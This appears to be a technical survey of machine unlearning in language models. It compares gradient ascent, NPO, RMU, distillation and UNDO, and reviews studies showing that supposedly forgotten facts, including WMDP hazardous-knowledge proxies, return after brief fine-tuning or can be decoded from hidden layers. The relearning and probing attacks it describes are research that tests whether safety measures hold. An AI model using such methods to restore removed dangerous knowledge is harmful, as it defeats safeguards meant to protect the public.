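
### What a very low probability reveals

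Comparing the answer's log-probability with the reference's is a simple test that needs no access to weights or hidden activations, and it flagged all the unlearned models in Kaleem's study. Other work has found the same pattern. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) reports that gradient ascent and NPO pushed forget-set likelihoods far below those of the retrained reference. *FaLW* (2026) reports that SalUn, a method that limits which parameters can change and also trains on the retain set, consistently produces lower forget-set probabilities than retraining does.

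Kaleem also cites a gap of 2.82 nats from Yang and Yeung as a case of the same effect, but that gap is in the opposite direction. Yang and Yeung's models gave held-out paraphrases of the forgotten facts a higher likelihood than a model that had never learned them did, which is a sign of leftover knowledge.

Part of the drop is general damage. In the two NPO runs on GPT-2, the right answers for the control people, which no model had learned, were 16 and 17 nats below the reference. The forgotten answers were a further 8 and 10 nats lower. So roughly two thirds of the drop was not specific to the forget set, but it still improves the forget loss. RMU did little general damage by this measure (1.2 nats, with an interval that includes zero) and lowered the forgotten answers by a further 6.7 nats. For every unlearned model, the interval for the part of the drop specific to the forgotten people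 excludes zero.

Over-suppression does not by itself show that the facts are still in the weights. In the three-number model, lowering the eraser's b from −2 to −8 while h stays at 0 makes the answer far less likely than in the reference, even though the model stores nothing about it. Kaleem's study has no model that is known to have lost the facts through unlearning, so we can't use it to estimate how often this happens. A suppressor can also stop at the reference's level and be mistaken for an eraser. Yang and Yeung subtracted a fixed amount from the logits of the forgotten answers, and in 12 of 45 cases the result passed all their output tests with the knowledge intact.

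Over-suppression may also leak the answer. If a model gives one city a much lower probability than the other plausible ones, someone who knows it has been through unlearning could guess that city is the answer. Kaleem didn't test this attack.

Output probabilities therefore contain a useful warning sign if a reference is available. But a loss that rewards ever lower likelihood trains the model to produce the very drop that an auditor would count against it.

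One response is to stop training early. Zhang and colleagues note that gradient ascent may bring a model closer to the retrained one before driving it away. On the two-author version of TOFU, the match was closest at the sixth gradient step and then got much worse. They add that the right stopping time varies from case to case without a clear pattern. With NPO, the match levelled off instead of getting much worse.

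That doesn't rule out over-suppression, because the match they measured is based on how likely wrong answers are relative to right ones. If a model lowers both likelihoods by the same factor, their ratio stays the same.

### Probes and relearning disagree

Experiments on the suppressed models showed that probes, the logit lens and relearning can all detect facts that a model still stores. But these tests disagree about ordinary unlearning methods.

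NPO and RMU seemed to have removed the facts when measured by the probe. On Qwen3, the probe predicted the right city for 11% to 17% of the forget people in the NPO models and 10% in the RMU model, compared with 10% in the reference. The relearning test indicated that the facts were still partly there. After fine-tuning on half of the forget people, the NPO and RMU models improved more on the other half than the reference did. Kaleem scores the NPO models at 0.70 to 0.84 on a scale where the reference is 0 and the original is 1.

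The logit lens gives a third result. On Qwen3, NPO had pushed the correct city below the reference's level in both the middle layers and the output, while RMU had left a partial trace of it in the middle layers.

Kaleem suggests that relearning speed may depend on weights that are still close to their original values, even when the hidden vectors no longer carry a linear signal. A linear probe can't detect a fact that the model encodes nonlinearly, or one that the model doesn't currently express but could quickly relearn. If this is right, a linear probe can score at chance on a model that is still far from erasure.

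The evidence is much stronger for RMU than for NPO. RMU's relearning AUROC was 0.82, while NPO's on Qwen3 was 0.58 to 0.61. With 48 independent, untied scores per model, the AUROC would fall between about 0.38 and 0.62 by chance in 95% of comparisons. All five NPO models were above 0.5, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the two on GPT-2 share one reference and the three on Qwen3 share another. Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one reference seed for each base model, so we don't know how much two references would differ. The 0-to-1 scale is also unstable. RMU scored 3.2 on it, presumably because the original model already answers everything correctly and has little room to improve.

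A fourth internal test failed on the known cases, so the distance that hidden vectors move is a poor guide to whether they have lost information. The test compares how far unlearning moved the hidden vectors for forget people and for controls, and counts the change as specific to the forget set if the first distance is at least 1.5 times the second. Kaleem applied it to LEACE, an edit that removes all linear information about a concept from hidden vectors. After the edit the probe's accuracy was zero, yet on GPT-2 the ratio was only 1.08 to 1.40, so the test rejected a real removal. On Qwen3 it passed a suppressed model with 27 of its 28 blocks unchanged.

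All of these results come from one single-author preprint. The models are tiny by current standards and each person has one fact with a one-token answer, so the results may differ for longer answers or knowledge from pretraining. The suppressed models also cover only one way of hiding a fact. I would put the most weight on the log-probability result, because the gaps are large and appear in both models, and less on exactly where NPO falls between erasure and suppression.

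### How far gradient difference overshoots

The retain term in gradient difference limits how far a model can go, but it doesn't bring the model back to the reference. Zhao and colleagues derived the size of the remaining gap for linear regression, in which the output is a weighted sum of the input's features. The loss is squared error, with a penalty on large weights. The unlearned model minimises

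R(θ) − ρF(θ)

where R is the retain loss including the penalty, F is the forget loss, and ρ sets the strength of forgetting. With ρ = 0 the minimum is the retrained reference.

The case of a single forget example is simple enough to derive here. Let e be the reference's error on it, meaning its prediction minus the true value, and let δ be the difference between the unlearned model's prediction and the reference's. The retain loss is quadratic and has its minimum at the reference, so moving the prediction by δ costs at least δ²/(2k). The number k is the example's leverage, which is large when the retain data barely constrain the prediction. On the same scale, the forget loss is (e + δ)²/2. The best δ therefore minimises

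δ²/(2k) − ρ(e + δ)²/2

Setting the derivative to zero gives δ/k = ρ(e + δ), and hence

δ = [ρk/(1 − ρk)] e

This requires ρk < 1. Above 1, the forget term outweighs the retain term and there is no minimum. The gap has the same sign as e, so gradient difference always leaves the prediction further from the truth than the reference's prediction.

Suppose the true value is 10, the reference predicts 7 and k = 0.5. The reference's error is e = −3. By another of the paper's formulas, the error of the original model, which did train on the example, is e/(1 + k) = −2.

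| Model | ρ | Gap as a multiple of e | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | −1/3 | 8 | −2 |
| Retrained reference | 0 | 0 | 7 | −3 |
| Gradient difference | 0.5 | 1/3 | 6 | −4 |
| Gradient difference | 1 | 1 | 4 | −6 |

At ρ = 1, the model's error is twice that of a model that never saw the example, and at ρ = 1.9 it would be twenty times as large. Any positive ρ produces a gap unless e is zero, which happens when the retain data already predict the example perfectly.

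For NPO, Zhao and colleagues multiply ρ by the weight on the gradient, which they hold fixed at its value for the reference. If we use the weight of 0.58 from the GPT-2 calculation, with ρ = 1 and k = 0.5, the gap falls from e to 0.41e. So NPO still overshoots here, but by less than gradient difference does.

With many forget examples the numbers become matrices. For any data a, the gap in the model's outputs is

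(ρ/n) K_af (I − (ρ/n) K_ff)^(−1) e_f

Here n is the number of training examples, I is the identity matrix, and e_f lists the reference's errors on the forget set. K_ff describes how strongly the forget examples affect their own and each other's predictions, and determines how much the errors are amplified. K_af extends the result to other data, a. When a is the retain set, the formula describes the side effects on knowledge the model should have kept.

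The formula is exact only for linear regression with squared error. For neural networks, it is an approximation near the reference. Zhao and colleagues tested it on a small digit classifier and on a small network that classifies photographs from precomputed features, starting from the reference and using a small ρ. For gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO, the predicted and actual gaps on the forget set correlated at 0.89 to 0.98.

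Real unlearning starts from the original model, though. When gradient difference started there with one digit classifier at the same ρ, it ended at a different solution, and the correlation was about zero.

In another comparison that did start from the original model, SimNPO seems to avoid the overshoot. After unlearning a whole digit class, its logits on that class typically differed from the reference's by 0.009, compared with 0.032 for NPO and 0.038 for gradient difference. But at SimNPO's default setting, its weights on the forget term had fallen to about 0.0001, which almost switched that term off. The reference was also made from the original model, by training it further on the retain data with the same optimiser, learning rate and number of steps. Any method without a forget term would reproduce the reference exactly, so the close match isn't evidence of erasure.

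The support is modest for language models. On TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Zhao and colleagues estimated leverage before unlearning and used it to rank examples by how far they would end up from the reference. The rank correlations were 0.26 to 0.49 for retain examples and 0.14 to 0.29 for forget examples, except for NPO on the two-author task, where the forget ranking was no better than chance. Simpler scores, such as each example's loss or gradient size, worked about as well, and none of the leverage estimates could predict the size of the gap.

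## Would a perfect output target erase the knowledge?

Gradient difference overshoots the retrained reference because its forget term keeps rewarding lower likelihood after the model has passed the reference's level. So perhaps the fault lies in the target, and a better one would fix it. The best imaginable target is the retrained reference's own output. Suppose we had that model and trained the original to give the same probability to every next token, on forget text and retain text alike. The usual loss for this is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

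KL = Σ_k q_k log(q_k / p_k)

Here q_k is the reference's probability for token k, and p_k is the probability from the model being trained. The sum is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Its derivative with respect to the logit z_k is p_k − q_k.

Suppose the reference assigns a forgotten answer a probability of 0.15 and the original model assigns it 0.99. The derivative of the loss with respect to that answer's logit is 0.99 − 0.15 = 0.84, so a training step lowers the logit. If that step lowers the probability too far, to 0.001, the derivative becomes −0.149 and the next step raises the logit. This loss therefore penalises over-suppression. It is still an output-likelihood loss, because the q_k are fixed numbers and the loss depends on the model only through the p_k.

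Nobody would unlearn this way in practice, since anyone who had the retrained reference could use it instead, but the method is a good test. If knowledge survives even this training, pushing likelihood too low can't fully explain why it survives.

### Unlearning Korean with a perfect teacher

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, ran this test in two settings. They trained all the models from scratch, so they knew what was in each one's training data.

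| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Retain set | English web text | Addition and subtraction |
| Forget set | Korean web text | Multiplication and division |
| Model size | 100 million parameters | 300 million parameters |
| Original's training | 1 billion tokens of each language | 1,000 steps on all four operations and English text, about 100 million tokens |
| Reference's training | 1 billion tokens of English | 1,000 steps on addition, subtraction and English text, about 100 million tokens |
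| Relearning data | About 8 million tokens of Korean | About 2 million tokens of multiplication, division and English text |

The arithmetic data included bare equations and short word problems, such as ones about sharing cookies. Lee and colleagues measured a model's ability by its loss on held-out text in the language setting and its accuracy on held-out problems in the arithmetic setting.

They then trained two further models (the students) to reproduce the output probabilities of the retrained reference (the teacher), a procedure called distillation. They used the KL loss on both retain and forget text. One student started from the original model's weights and the other from random weights. The KL divergence fell to nearly zero for both students in both settings.

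This training was much heavier than most unlearning runs. In the arithmetic setting, the matching took 1,000 steps, with the same batch size as the original model's training and a higher peak learning rate. If unlearning failed to reach stored knowledge only because fine-tuning is brief, this run should have done better.

Finally, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both students and the reference on forget-set data for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates between 0.000001 and 0.001. They measured performance every five steps and kept the best result across the learning rates each time, to imitate an attacker who can try many settings. Even so, the 8 million tokens of Korean used for fine-tuning were less than 1% of the Korean text in the original model's training data.

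The student that started from the original quickly regained Korean and multiplication. The student that started from random weights relearned slowly, at about the same rate as the reference. The gap between the students appeared at every learning rate and in the best-case curves.

### The starting weights decide the outcome

Both students had the same teacher, loss function and kind of data, and both ended with a loss near zero. A developer who looked only at the loss would have rated them equally good. But the students had different starting weights, which determined how fast the forgotten ability came back.

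The random student also helps rule out the possibility that exposure to Korean text during matching was enough on its own to make Korean easier to learn later. Both students processed large amounts of Korean text during matching, yet the random student relearned about as slowly as the reference, which had never seen any Korean.

The student that started from the original had more total training, because the original was itself trained before the matching. That could explain some of the student's speed. A better control would be a model trained only on English for just as long and then matched to the reference. But extra training on English or addition seems unlikely to account for rapid gains in Korean or multiplication.

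The derivative p_k − q_k helps explain the result. Once the outputs match, it is zero for every token, so the loss no longer changes any weight. Training that starts from the original's weights can reach nearby weights that give the right outputs without removing anything that has stopped affecting them. Weight decay still shrinks the weights, but if the matching in the language setting covered 2 billion tokens in full-length sequences, the decay of 0.1 would shrink an otherwise unchanged weight by only about 3%.

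Lee gives a similar account in a personal essay, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. He argues that a network learns weights that are useful for prediction and shared by many abilities, rather than keeping each ability in a separate part that training could remove. Fine-tuning can then reconnect an input to machinery that is still there, which is easier than rebuilding it. He says he has no formal argument for why this must happen, although experiments on unlearning generally fit it.

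The result concerns broad skills on which the original model was trained extensively; Korean made up half of its training data. A handful of facts might be easier to remove, or might leave less for fine-tuning to reconnect, but we can't tell which from these experiments.

### Coverage: the outputs match only where someone looked

Output matching can fail in two ways. In a *coverage* gap, the model matches the reference on the prompts used in training but still gives the forgotten answer to others. In a *depth* gap, the model matches the reference on every prompt, but its weights still hold the knowledge, so fine-tuning brings it back quickly. Training on more prompts can narrow a coverage gap but does nothing about depth.

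Yang and Yeung measured the coverage gap directly. They taught language models four invented facts to forget and four to keep, with three phrasings of each fact. They used nine models from five families, none larger than 1.7 billion parameters, and five random seeds per model. Across the resulting 45 cases, they compared 820 unlearned models.

Researchers often judge an unlearned model by the KL divergence between its outputs and the reference's on the phrasings used in training. Yang and Yeung took the models that did well on this measure and tested them on phrasings used in neither training nor unlearning. If training had used "The capital of Zorvia is", for instance, a held-out phrasing might be "Zorvia is governed from". On these held-out phrasings, the loss on the forget facts averaged 2.82 nats below the loss on facts a model had never learned (confidence interval 2.48 to 3.16), which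 corresponds to a probability about 17 times as high. The models still had much of the knowledge under new phrasings, even though they matched the reference on the training ones.

A model can have both this fault and over-suppression, making the likelihood of a forgotten answer far too low on trained phrasings and too high on new ones.

One method in the comparison, which Yang and Yeung call KL reversion, closely resembles the perfect-teacher experiment. It trains the model to match the base model's outputs on the forget facts and the pre-unlearning model's outputs on everything else. The base model had never learned the invented facts, so its outputs are a sensible target, and the method doesn't need a retrained reference. KL reversion did well by the usual standard. Yang and Yeung report that it and task-vector negation (described below) came within about 2 to 4 nats of the reference's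 outputs on trained phrasings, compared with about 5 to 7 for gradient ascent and NPO.

Evaluating the models on held-out phrasings reversed that verdict. A statistical test compared each model's results on the forget facts with those on 16 facts it had never learned. For KL reversion, gradient ascent and NPO, the test rejected 77% to 87% of the unlearned models because they still favoured the forgotten answers. Although KL reversion had a reasonable target, it changed the outputs mainly for the wording used in its loss.

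Methods that edit the weights more directly generalised better across phrasings. Task-vector negation first trains a separate copy of the base model on the forget facts alone and records how its weights change. It then subtracts a multiple of that change from the model to be unlearned:

θ_new = θ_old − c(θ_F − θ_base)

Here θ_F is the copy trained on the forget facts, and Yang and Yeung tried values of c from 0.5 to 2. Another method learns which weights to set to zero in one matrix of each feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately. With both methods, the forgetting carried over to new phrasings, but they also damaged the facts the model should have kept.

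The zeroing method is especially informative because it differs from KL reversion only in the changes training can make. Both use the same KL objective, but KL reversion can adjust any weight by any amount, while zeroing can only switch weights off. Under Yang and Yeung's stricter standard, a model had to be about as close to the reference on held-out phrasings as two retrained references are to each other, with limited damage elsewhere. Of the models made by zeroing, 16 out of 100 passed, and none of those made by KL reversion did. As in the Korean experiment, the same loss led to different outcomes.

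Only 38 of the 820 models met this standard, and 29 of them were from the Qwen family, where it was easiest to meet. Retraining gives slightly different results each time. When Yang and Yeung rebuilt a reference three times, the values for individual facts typically shifted by up to 0.93 nats. For Qwen the figure was 2.92 nats, so a Qwen model could differ from its reference by that much and still pass. With a single tolerance of 0.82 nats for all families, only four models would have passed.

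This randomness also makes a perfect target harder to define. Yong and colleagues define the standard for erasure as the whole distribution of models that retraining could produce. A single retrained reference model is one sample from that distribution, so matching its outputs exactly would also reproduce accidents of that particular run.

The coverage evidence is limited because each case involved only four forget facts and the models are small. Each fact had only three phrasings, so it is perhaps unsurprising that forgetting failed to generalise. Adding hundreds of paraphrases to the forget set would probably help.

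A perfect output target wouldn't erase the knowledge in every model. Yang and Yeung built one that sends any prompt naming a forgotten subject to the base model and every other prompt to the model that knows the facts. Rewording the question has no effect as long as the name appears, and the knowledge remains intact. The held-out test detected this model in 35 of the 45 cases because only its answers about forgotten subjects came from the base model, which left a statistical mismatch with its other answers. It passed in the other 10 cases, as the models with reduced logits in the previous section sometimes did.

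Yang and Yeung conclude that no finite set of prompts can certify erasure for arbitrary models. A model could behave like the reference on every prompt in the set and like the original on all others. Their argument applies to tests that use only the model's outputs, not to an auditor who can inspect the weights or fine-tune the model.

### Depth: full agreement still leaves the weights open

Now suppose that someone could check every possible prompt. Two models could agree on all of them and still respond differently to fine-tuning.

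Two models can have identical outputs even if only one of them computes the forgotten answers. To build such a pair, we add extra units to one layer of the retrained reference and set all their outgoing weights to zero, so the units can't affect the output for any input. In one version, the incoming weights make these units compute the forgotten answers, and in the other the incoming weights are random. Both versions are the same size, and no output test could tell them apart.

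Fine-tuning quickly distinguishes the two versions. The gradient on an outgoing weight is the unit's activation multiplied by the error signal at the place the weight leads to, so it can be nonzero even when the weight is zero. The first training steps therefore start to connect the extra units. This gives one version access to answers that its extra units already compute, while the other gets only noise and has to learn the answers almost from nothing.

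More generally, the effect of fine-tuning depends on gradients as well as outputs. Suppose we take one small step, of size η, that raises the log-likelihood of a text A. To first order, the log-likelihood of another text B changes by

η ∇log p(A) · ∇log p(B)

This is the inner product of two gradients with respect to the weights. If it is large, training on A also brings back B. Two models can give the same probabilities to A and B and still have very different gradients. In the three-number model, for example, for each unit the first step adds to A's logit, B's logit rises by 1 in the suppressor but only 1/37 in the eraser. The KL loss compares probabilities, so it does not constrain this product.

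The Korean result may be an example only of coverage, not of depth. Lee and colleagues measured a KL divergence near zero on a sample of text, which doesn't establish agreement on every input. Even within a sample, if the average divergence is 0.01 nats, up to 1% of positions could still differ by 1 nat or more. The student that started from the original model might therefore still write good Korean after some unusual prompt, and its fast relearning might build on that ability.

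This objection means the experiment can't show that the student matched the reference's outputs everywhere and differed only internally. But it weakens the conclusion about the loss less, for three reasons.

The random student also matched the teacher only on a sample of prompts, but it relearned slowly. If the other student still produced Korean on prompts outside the sample, that ability came from its starting weights, and the training loss did not reflect it.

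Coverage was also unusually good in the arithmetic setting. The multiplication problems used whole numbers from 1 to 20, which allows only 400 ordered pairs, so 1,000 steps of matching would have gone through them many times. Word problems vary more, but Lee and colleagues generated them from templates. The matching is therefore unlikely to have missed a large part of the ordinary multiplication problems, and the student still relearned fast.

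The relearning data also resembled the matching data. In the language setting, both came from the same collection of Korean web text, so fine-tuning began on the kind of text where the student's outputs already closely matched the reference's.

Searching for prompts on which the matched student produces good Korean would still be useful, for example by giving it translated passages or long Korean contexts. If the search succeeded, coverage would explain part of the result now attributed to depth. A failed search would strengthen the case for depth without proving it. A developer can't train on every input, so the best output matching can achieve is a loss near zero on a large sample.

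### Distilling into fresh weights

If the starting weights preserve the knowledge, a natural remedy is to start from different ones. This worked when a student with random starting weights learned from a perfect teacher. Lee and colleagues next asked whether an ordinary unlearned model could replace the retrained reference as the teacher.

The experiments used gradient difference, MaxEnt and RMU to unlearn Korean. MaxEnt pushes the model's predictions on forget text towards a uniform distribution, while RMU pushes hidden activations for forget text in a random direction. Each method ran at eight learning rates, and the table gives the range of results in nats per token. Before unlearning, the loss was 4.94 on English and 3.47 on Korean.

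| Method | English loss after unlearning | Korean loss after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 4.99–5.08 | 30.6–35.1 |
| MaxEnt | 4.94–4.99 | 11.3–12.4 |
| RMU | 5.46–9.85 | 7.3–11.3 |

A uniform guess over the 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary would give a loss of 12.45 nats. MaxEnt's loss ended just below that level, as its target implies, while gradient difference's loss rose far above it. Yet all three unlearned models regained Korean quickly in the relearning test, so MaxEnt's bounded target didn't make the forgetting last.

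Lee and colleagues then distilled each unlearned model into a new one with random weights, a procedure they call Unlearn-and-Distill. The new models relearned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the retrained reference. This held even when the teacher came from gradient difference, so a student can learn from a badly over-suppressed model without inheriting the ability suppressed in the teacher. In the perfect-teacher experiment, the student had almost no over-suppression but relearned fast. Fixing either over-suppression or fast relearning may therefore leave the other in place.

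The quality of the teacher matters because a teacher that still solves some forbidden problems can pass on part of the ability through its outputs. In the arithmetic setting, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. MaxEnt did better on both, with 80% and 1.3%. The student distilled from the RMU model relearned faster than the other students, though still more slowly than the RMU model itself.

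*Bitter Lessons* connects this to research on subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from apparently unrelated data. According to the essay, the traits transfer only when both models start from the same base model, which would explain why a randomly initialized student doesn't acquire the teacher's hidden abilities. One could test this explanation by starting the student from the same random weights the teacher had before training. If sharing those weights lets hidden abilities transfer, that student should relearn Korean faster than one with different random weights.

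### UNDO: damage the weights, then repair them

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as training a new model. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed a cheaper version, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It starts with an unlearned model and partly destroys a copy of it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, β sets the size of the noise, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the amount of damage. The weights don't change when α = 0, and the copy becomes a freshly initialised network when α and β are both 1. At a typical setting of α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains noise multiplied by 0.06, so most of the damage comes from shrinking the weights.

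The damaged copy then becomes the student, and the unlearned model its teacher. Distillation stops when the student recovers 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the pretraining data. The damage affects all the weights, but distillation mainly repairs those that help reproduce the teacher's outputs. Since these outputs contain little Korean or multiplication, training on them should do little to rebuild either ability.

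This also suggests why a small α protects less well. Shrinking every weight by a tenth weakens the stored ability but leaves its pattern largely in place, so fine-tuning can strengthen the ability again.

Lee and colleagues measured robustness on a scale from the unlearned model to the retrained reference:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_reference − P_unlearned)

P is performance on the forget set after relearning. If the unlearned model recovered to 90% accuracy, the reference reached 50% and the UNDO model reached 60%, the score would be (60 − 90)/(50 − 90) = 0.75.

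The experiments used values of α from 0.1 to 0.8. In the language setting, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the amount of retraining, and even α = 0.2 gave a noticeable improvement. In the arithmetic setting, UNDO made a meaningful difference only when α was about 0.55 or higher. Changing β had much less effect, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work.

At α = 0.6, UNDO resisted relearning after both 40 and 500 steps better than sharpness-aware minimization and RepNoise, two methods designed for this purpose. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights whose outputs change little under small disturbances, and RepNoise adds noise to the hidden activations for forget text.

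At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of the retrained reference with 60% to 80% of the compute. The saving may be smaller, because Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps. An ordinary step consists of a forward pass and a backward pass, and the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. Distillation adds a forward pass through the teacher, so each step takes about a third more compute. With batches of equal size, 60% to 80% of the steps would then take 80% to 107% of the compute used for retraining.

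A clearer advantage is that UNDO needs very little labelling. To retrain without the forget set, a developer has to find every relevant document in the pretraining data. Unlearning needed labels for only about 0.01% of the data, and the distillation could use unlabelled text.

Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about 2 billion parameters. They tested it on the biology and cybersecurity parts of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. They first unlearned the material with MaxEnt or RMU, then applied UNDO with α = 0.25 and β = 0. The relearning attacks varied the data, the length of the text and the learning rate, and some also shrank and perturbed the weights slightly before fine-tuning.

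UNDO slowed relearning for both subjects and with both unlearning methods. But it also reduced general knowledge, with an average loss of 4.88% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. When Lee and colleagues tried more damage, distillation couldn't repair it:

| α | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would score 0.25. Lee and colleagues blame the small amount of distillation data. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion that Gemma-2-2B had trained on. In the smaller experiments, recovery at α = 0.6 took about 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic. If the language figure carried over, Gemma would need about 700 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times what they used. A large developer could afford this, particularly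 if it already planned to distil the model into a smaller one for everyday use.

*Bitter Lessons* draws the stronger conclusion that enough damage to the weights is necessary but not sufficient for lasting removal, and that robust unlearning with little compute may be impossible. The Korean and arithmetic results fit this view, since protection grew with the amount of damage and retraining. But they cover only a few methods on small models and can't rule out a more targeted edit that destroys only the relevant weights. The WMDP results don't settle the question either, because at the level of damage Gemma could recover from, UNDO balanced general ability and resistance to relearning about as well as competing methods did.

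## Which solution does training reach in practice?

An output-likelihood loss permits both suppression and erasure, so only experiments can show which one ordinary training produces. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) devised an early relearning test in which the model can't simply learn the tested facts again.

### Recovering facts that nobody taught again

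Deeb and Roger, like Kaleem, fine-tune the unlearned model on one group of forgotten facts and measure its accuracy on a second, independent group. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975, for example, doesn't reveal when Pac-Man came out. If accuracy on the second group recovers anyway, the information must have still been in the weights.

They also give a definition of removal that doesn't mention a retrained reference. Suppose the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and the model had learned that date. Unlearning has removed the date if the final weights would not differ in any predictable way. With Y for the answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the unlearning procedure, this means

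I(U(θ); Y) = 0

This mutual information compares possible answers to one question, so it avoids the earlier problem that a hidden vector identifies its question. A model that never trained on the fact meets the condition automatically, but one that over-suppresses the true date fails it because the unusually low probability reveals the answer.

Most of Deeb and Roger's experiments used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU, and WMDP questions without near-duplicates. A fourth set paired invented names with random birth years, which the model first learned through fine-tuning. They applied unlearning to plain sentences, then fine-tuned the model on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 157 others. They compared gradient difference, RMU and training on random incorrect answers, but did not test NPO. The main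 results cover only runs in which the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on retained material.

For the pretrained facts, accuracy on the second group returned nearly to its original level. Deeb and Roger calculate a recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy after fine-tuning by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. This rate was at least 88% for every method, though guessing inflates it somewhat. If the original model scored 80% on four-option questions, guessing alone would give a rate of 31%, and a rate of 88% would mean that a little over 80% of the accuracy above guessing level had returned. The facts often came back even without the retain loss, so the need to protect other abilities doesn't explain the result.

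For the invented birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and random incorrect answers were below 35%. Since no model can score above 100%, their accuracy was below 35% too. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same fine-tuning, and each score has an uncertainty of up to 5.5 percentage points. These two methods, which both use output-likelihood losses, therefore left little that the test could detect.

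That negative result is more credible because the test did detect suppression where it was known to exist. Deeb and Roger trained birthdays into the lower half of a model's layers, froze that half and applied gradient difference to the upper half. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and their test brought it back to 83%. When gradient difference could change every layer, the test mostly failed to recover the birthdays. The runs also differed in their retain sets and settings, but the contrast suggests that the gradient can reach and remove stored facts.

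Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse. Another possible reason is that pretraining presents a fact in many contexts, while the unlearning data contained only a few rewordings of it. If either explanation is right, benchmarks such as TOFU, where the model also learns about invented authors through fine-tuning, could make a method look more thorough than it would be on pretrained knowledge.

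Neither half of the result is conclusive. Deeb and Roger had no model that lacked the pretrained facts, so they relied on choosing pretrained facts that are hard to infer from one another. The birthday result comes from one dataset, and the test did recover the information in an earlier version that contained a few repeated names with different birthdays. The test could also miss facts that unlearning suppressed separately, because recovering one would not recover the others.

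### Decoding answers from the hidden layers

Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for remaining knowledge without changing the unlearned model. Their probe started as a copy of the unembedding matrix, and they trained it to generate answers from the hidden vectors of a single layer. They used 80% of the forget-set questions for training and tested the probe on the remaining 20%. They repeated this at each layer on TOFU, MUSE-News (the benchmark of BBC articles) and the biology part of WMDP.

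On TOFU, nearly every method leaked more from hidden layers than from the output. On MUSE-News, probes recovered text from several layers even when the model rarely reproduced it. The WMDP models unlearned with gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO scored close to zero at the output, but probes still extracted substantial hazardous content. RMU leaked more than NPO or SimNPO on WMDP, although it had scored better than both on the multiple-choice version.

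One MUSE-News question asks what year, according to Elton John, Paul O'Grady hosted the stag party for him and David Furnish. The NPO model answered 2004, while a probe on one of its late layers produced the correct answer, 2005. But John and Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005, so a model that had never read the article could plausibly guess the year.

A retrained reference would show how often such guesses succeed, but Reisizadeh and colleagues probed only the original and unlearned models. The probe may also have learned about the people in its test questions from its own training data, because TOFU has 20 questions about each author and the split may not keep all of them in either the training set or the test set. The results show that the hidden layers support better answers than the model outputs, but not how much of the difference comes from memory of the forget set.

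Reisizadeh and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on a small part of the forget set for 75 steps. Each cell below gives the score before and after this fine-tuning. The TOFU score is the percentage of generated answers that imply the true answer, and the MUSE-News scores measure overlap with the true text or answer.

| Method | TOFU answers | MUSE-News verbatim text | MUSE-News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
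| Original, without fine-tuning | 26.7 | 56.3 | 63.7 |
| Gradient difference | 22.4 → 31.9 | 22.5 → 73.2 | 53.4 → 57.1 |
| NPO | 18.6 → 20.4 | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 → 22.4 | 13.9 → 78.9 | 47.1 → 52.7 |
| RMU | 17.4 → 26.4 | – | – |

Two of the verbatim scores ended above the original model's 56.3, so the fine-tuning must have taught the models some of the text. Deeb and Roger's split avoids this problem. The TOFU column is better for comparing methods. NPO regained only 1.8 points, while RMU returned almost to the original level. The birthdays in Deeb and Roger's study and the birth cities in Kaleem's also came back more readily after RMU than after the output-likelihood methods tested there. All three datasets contain invented facts that the models learned by fine-tuning.

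### How learning rate and repeated requests change the outcome

Stronger training might erase knowledge that a brief run does not. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and the number of successive unlearning requests. They call forgetting reversible if brief fine-tuning nearly restores accuracy on the forget set, and catastrophic if unlearning also ruins accuracy on the retain set. The ideal is irreversible forgetting that isn't catastrophic.

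The study's main model was Yi-6B, and the data were arXiv abstracts and GitHub code. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set. After a single unlearning request, gradient ascent at the highest of four small learning rates lowered forget accuracy to 58.2%, and fine-tuning on the forget set then restored most of the lost accuracy. The table shows longer sequences of requests, with each cell giving the accuracy after unlearning and then after fine-tuning on all the forgotten text.

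| Learning rate | Requests | Gradient ascent, forget | Gradient ascent, retain | NPO, forget | NPO, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 100 | 16.8 → 80.8 | 14.4 → 65.2 | 78.3 → 81.2 | 64.1 → 65.5 |
| 0.000005 | 100 | 9.1 → 80.0 | 6.2 → 65.0 | 51.0 → 82.7 | 52.3 → 65.5 |
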